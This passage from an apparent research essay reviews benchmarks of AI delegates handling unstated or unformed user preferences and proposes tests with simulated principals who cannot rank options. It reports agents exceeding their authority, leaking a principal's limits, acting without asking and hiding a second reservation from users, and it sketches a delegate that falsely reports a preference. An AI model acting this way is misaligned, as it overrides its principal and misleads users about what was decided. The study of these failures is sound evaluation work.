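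When constraints were unclear, agents completed only 2 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by an average of 73 points. Compliance fell from 98.7% to 46.6% when the constraints were ambiguous and to 4.7% when they were missing. When they were missing, every run that completed the task broke a constraint. An agent cannot obey a constraint it hasn't been told about, so the 4.7% is a poor measure of obedience. Agents could have asked what they were allowed to do, but they rarely did.

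Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, so they estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under full instructions. This raised the success rate by 24.1 points when the goal was missing and by 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. An agent often has to stop if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish the job without knowing about a constraint. Similarly, nothing prevents a delegate choosing between A and B from signing without knowing the relevant preference.

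How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs with a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Developers may therefore be able to make a delegate ask more often without training a new model.

But asking more often is not enough. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 people, including retired beginners and busy managers, who each put web tasks in their own words. Nine agents worked from these requests and could ask up to five questions per task. Across the 3,330 runs of the main experiment, the agents asked only 609 questions, and just 24% of those were about a requirement the user had left out. Average task completion was 0.689 with the original instructions and 0.441 with the reworded ones. When the researchers forced one agent, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least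 one question before acting, its completion on the reworded requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

Better questions would have recovered only part of the loss. Among the runs that scored lower than those given the original request, 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent tried to act on what the user had said but got it wrong. The simulated users also believed that the agent had done the job in 56% of failed action tasks, and in 27% after seeing what had changed on the website.

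### What makes the newest models stop

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched her name. They varied what the search returned and measured how often agents acted without asking, averaged over 16 such requests.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
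|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search returned a count of two, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always looked up the second reservation and then cancelled neither. When nothing signalled a second reservation, they were no more careful than the earlier agents. Zhao and colleagues prove that this has to happen, because an agent will act before its first question equally often in two situations if nothing it can read distinguishes them.

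A delegate that has the freelancer's comparisons is closer to the second row of the table. The record contains a sign that the question is open, but the delegate has to work out what the comparisons imply. More reasoning may help. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it looked up the second reservation rose from under 10% to over 90%. It then acted in fewer than 5% of runs with two reservations, but still acted in almost every run with only one.

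A warning in the prompt was less selective. When two reservations fit, an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised reduced how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of them much less willing to act when only one reservation fit, which is the drawback of penalising every unsettled question.

Making the action reversible had a worse effect. Agents that had held back became more willing to act, but 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the second reservation in at most half of those runs. Users therefore often lacked the information they needed to notice a mistake and undo it.

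Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if it has dealt with every assumption behind the action. It can check an assumption, get the user's answer or authorisation, or disclose the doubt while the user can still undo the action. This standard works even for the experienced freelancer, who can authorise either contract.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

Two shopping benchmarks go further and include preferences that the user does not have at the start. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel bookings, with simulated users who have up to four kinds of preference:

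- *Hard underspecification*: the user has a firm preference and reveals it only if asked, such as a shoe size.
- *Soft underspecification*: the user has a preference but would give partial credit to an option that fails it.
- *Unachievable*: the user wants something that is not available and accepts a fallback once the agent explains this.
- *Triggered*: the user forms the preference only when the agent mentions a particular feature, such as carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe.

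The first kind is an unelicited preference, and the last is a simple version of an unformed one. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The table gives its average score for each kind, where 1 means it satisfied every preference of that kind.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | 0.80 | 0.88 |
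| Soft underspecification | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The soft scores are high partly because models still earn credit when they miss a soft preference. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for every model. That holds for shopping, where no model scored above 0.30, but there were only about 35 triggered preferences across the 100 tasks. In travel, three of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did slightly worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones under the standard prompt.

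A second prompt made the models decide at every step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. It barely affected the stronger models, but Llama 3.1 asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may respond better to it.

CoShop is a benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on their model of how people form preferences. It makes the user's learning part of the task. An agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, and the pair succeeds only if it is the target item.

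Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when given all the shopper's preferences at the start. When it instead had a conversation with the shopper, the two found the target only 27.6% of the time. Most failures occurred before the shopper chose, since the target was among the five recommendations in only about 32% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tended to end the conversation early, despite having little information about what the shopper wanted.

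GPT-5.2's results help separate unelicited preferences from unformed ones. Its success rate with the shopper was 57.0% when asking could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed an example or an explanation. A fifth of its questions asked the shopper to confirm things they had already said. Agents showed examples but often described them only by features the shopper had already mentioned, and none of the five models gave technical explanations without being asked.

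When Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Similarly, a delegate that shows the inexperienced freelancer a calendar should include the late calls and short notice, even if the freelancer asked only about the number of hours.

### Asking while negotiating

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark in Liu's *Faithful Delegates?*, tests whether agents ask when their principal has told them to. It combines each of 252 situations with seven tactics by the other side, for 1,764 scenarios. The principal sets two thresholds. The agent may accept any offer above the higher one and none below the lower one, and it must ask about anything in between because the principal has explicitly reserved that decision.

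Liu ran 17 open-weight models on the 1,435 scenarios in the test set. A run counted as a *faithful success* if it ended in the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models achieved this in 6% to 75% of runs, compared with 92% for a careful rule-based agent. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had a breach in 18% of its agreements.

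Many of these breaches did not involve missing preferences. Models disclosed their principal's limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of runs, and this was the most common breach for 13 of the 17 models. Breaches of authority are more relevant here because they include accepting an offer in the middle band without asking the principal. Models either breached their authority or shared protected documents without approval in 2% to 23% of runs, although asking took only one turn. In some scenarios, the principal raised the minimum during the negotiation, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met only the old minimum.

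The best current agents would probably do better than the models Liu tested. Liu did not include the leading closed models, and ran the tested models with reasoning turned off or, for the gpt-oss models, set to low. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, it became far more careful.

### A correct answer behind every gap

Liu's simulated principal approves any offer at or above the current minimum. The agent has to ask about offers in the middle band, but this rule already determines the reply. A real principal might be unable to decide on such an offer, but the benchmark doesn't include that case.

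*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests bargaining over a price with TERMS-Bench, which leaves no gaps in the buyer's preferences. A buyer's utility is its limit minus the price, so any two deals can be ranked. The decision tasks in *Loyal Agents* have several options with different features, but the answer key contains only the option with the highest value, and only an exact match counts as correct. If a principal could not rank two of the options, one of them would still be wrong under the key.

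The benchmarks with incomplete requests have the same feature, because their designers start with a complete request and remove something. One of Huang and colleagues' tasks asks for the number of lines in a file. An ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, but the evaluator still checks for the line count. A user who wanted any suitable summary would have been happy with many of the answers that fail. Wen and colleagues likewise score every answer against the original question.

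In CoShop, the target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly, and the simulated shopper prefers the target's value for every feature. But the real person might have picked the item arbitrarily from three sweaters they could not rank. Some of the 25 people in Saracay and colleagues' own study still stated no preference after getting help, whereas a simulated shopper always has one. *ACCORD* also uses a target product for shopping, and a single correct option for each travel booking. Even its flexible users have an exact satisfaction score for a second-best option.

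This assumption also affects how developers train agents to ask. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start with a detailed description of an image, hide some of the details, and reward an assistant for recovering them through questions:

reward = total importance of the hidden details recovered ÷ total importance of all the hidden details

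In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely with fewer questions. But every training case hides at least one detail. If nothing were hidden, the formula would divide zero by zero, so it cannot reward an assistant for accepting that there is nothing to recover.

The instructions for the simulated users differ more than the answer keys do.

| Source | What the simulated user has | How it replies when that does not settle the question |
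|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A profile and the original instruction | As a person with that profile plausibly would |
| *ACCORD* | A list of preferences and rules for revealing each one | Consistently with the list, with a second model checking each reply |
| Saracay and colleagues | The preferences formed so far | Only from those preferences |
| Liu | A minimum value and a list of documents | By a fixed rule for approving or refusing |
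| Pranav M R and colleagues | The complete image description | Without details that the description does not support |

When an agent asks about something the instruction leaves open, the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* can invent a preference, much as participants do in studies of constructed preferences, but the checker ignores it. On action tasks with the original instructions, forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question lowered task completion from 0.583 to 0.472, because the user's answers added constraints that the checker did not account for. The checker also failed agents that stopped before the final step because the user had asked to review a draft first. This happened in 11.2% of the runs that lost points. Li and colleagues at least collect the user's own rating as a second score, which makes these conflicts visible.

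Pranav M R and colleagues' simulated user comes closer to having no answer. If the assistant asks what wood a table is made of and the description doesn't mention it, the user should not name one. But the reward covers only hidden details, so it isn't affected by what the assistant does with that reply. The assistant can learn to avoid such questions, but not how to act when an important question has no answer.

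Zhao and colleagues' reservation tests need no answer key, because cancelling either reservation without asking counts as a mistake, whichever one the user meant. The tests score the agent's conduct, so they would work equally well if the user had no reservation in mind. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* includes questions to which "uncertain" is a sensible answer, but the models it tests answer questions about preferences and do not act for anyone.

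None of the ten papers with benchmarks or training methods described here includes a principal who understands two options, has thought about them and still cannot rank them. *ACCORD* compares itself with six earlier benchmarks and finds that they focus on preferences the user already holds. An agent could therefore do well on all of these tests by assuming that every question has an answer. With the experienced freelancer, an agent that assumed this would keep asking or invent a ranking.

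### Matched principals

A test for this needs principals who look identical until the delegate asks a question. Suppose two freelancers have the same four contracts on offer and the same record, with four comparisons that put w between 0.5 and 0.6. One has a hidden weight of 0.52 and prefers B by 1.2 points, so they answer "B" when asked "A or B?". The other has the whole range rather than a single weight, and answers that they cannot rank the two.

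The two freelancers should also agree on everything the second can rank. For example, both prefer B to D, and both would prefer A to B if A paid 85. That way, other questions reveal as little as possible about which freelancer the delegate is working for.

Zhao and colleagues' proof applies directly to this design. Nothing distinguishes the two freelancers before the first question, so the rate at which a delegate signs without asking should be the same for both. If the rates differ over many runs, something in the test, perhaps the wording of the opening request, is revealing which freelancer is which. The evaluator should also give identical conduct before the first reply the same score for both.

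The test needs at least two principals, including one who prefers A, because a delegate that always signs B would do well with the first freelancer by luck. With a weight of 0.58, A is worth 59 points to the second freelancer and B is worth 56.3. Two more principals cover unformed preferences and ties.

| Principal | Answer to "A or B?" | Answer after seeing a calendar | Answer if A paid 81 | What the delegate should do |
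|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.52 | B | B | B | Sign B |
| Weight of 0.58 | A | A | A | Sign A |
| No weight yet, but 0.52 after seeing a calendar | "I can't tell yet" | B | B, but only after the calendar | Show the calendar, then sign B |
| Weight of 7/13 | "They're equal" | "They're equal" | A | Sign either |
| Whole range from 0.5 to 0.6 | "I can't rank them" | "I can't rank them" | "I can't rank them" | Ask who should choose, then follow the answer |

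A language model playing the last principal might give in and name a contract after the third question. It would be safer to have ordinary code work out each answer, using the multi-utility rule for the last principal, and have the language model only put the answer into words. Liu and Zhang and colleagues already control the other side's offers in a similar way, and the second model that checks replies in *ACCORD* could catch mistakes in the wording.

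The principal should also have a separate way to refuse more questions. Some of Pranav M R and colleagues' simulated users run out of patience. A delegate told "please stop asking" learns nothing about A and B, whereas "I have thought about it and cannot rank them" is important information. Each version also needs a variant in which the principal is unavailable, to test whether the delegate guesses reasonably.

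Scoring is easier than with real people because the designers know which kind of gap they created. The outcome and conduct scores can then work as they would for any other delegate. Every principal prefers contract B to contract D, so D provides a check on the test. A delegate fails if it signs D, and it wastes a question if it asks which of B and D the principal prefers.

Simulated principals still need to be checked against real ones. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were politer and wordier than the real ones and gave more complete information at the start. Real people who cannot rank two contracts may say "whatever you think", change the subject, or pick one to end the conversation. Recordings of interviews with undecided people could supply more realistic wording for the simulations.

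Three delegates illustrate what the matched principals would add. The first never asks and always signs A. It loses 1.2 points for the freelancer with a weight of 0.52, so an ordinary hidden-answer benchmark would catch it. The second asks once and accepts the reply, even if it is "I can't rank them". The third repeats the question until the freelancer names a contract, then signs it and reports that the freelancer preferred it. If every principal has an answer ready, the second and third delegates behave identically and get full marks. With the freelancer who has no ranking, the third delegate reports a preference that the freelancer doesn't have.
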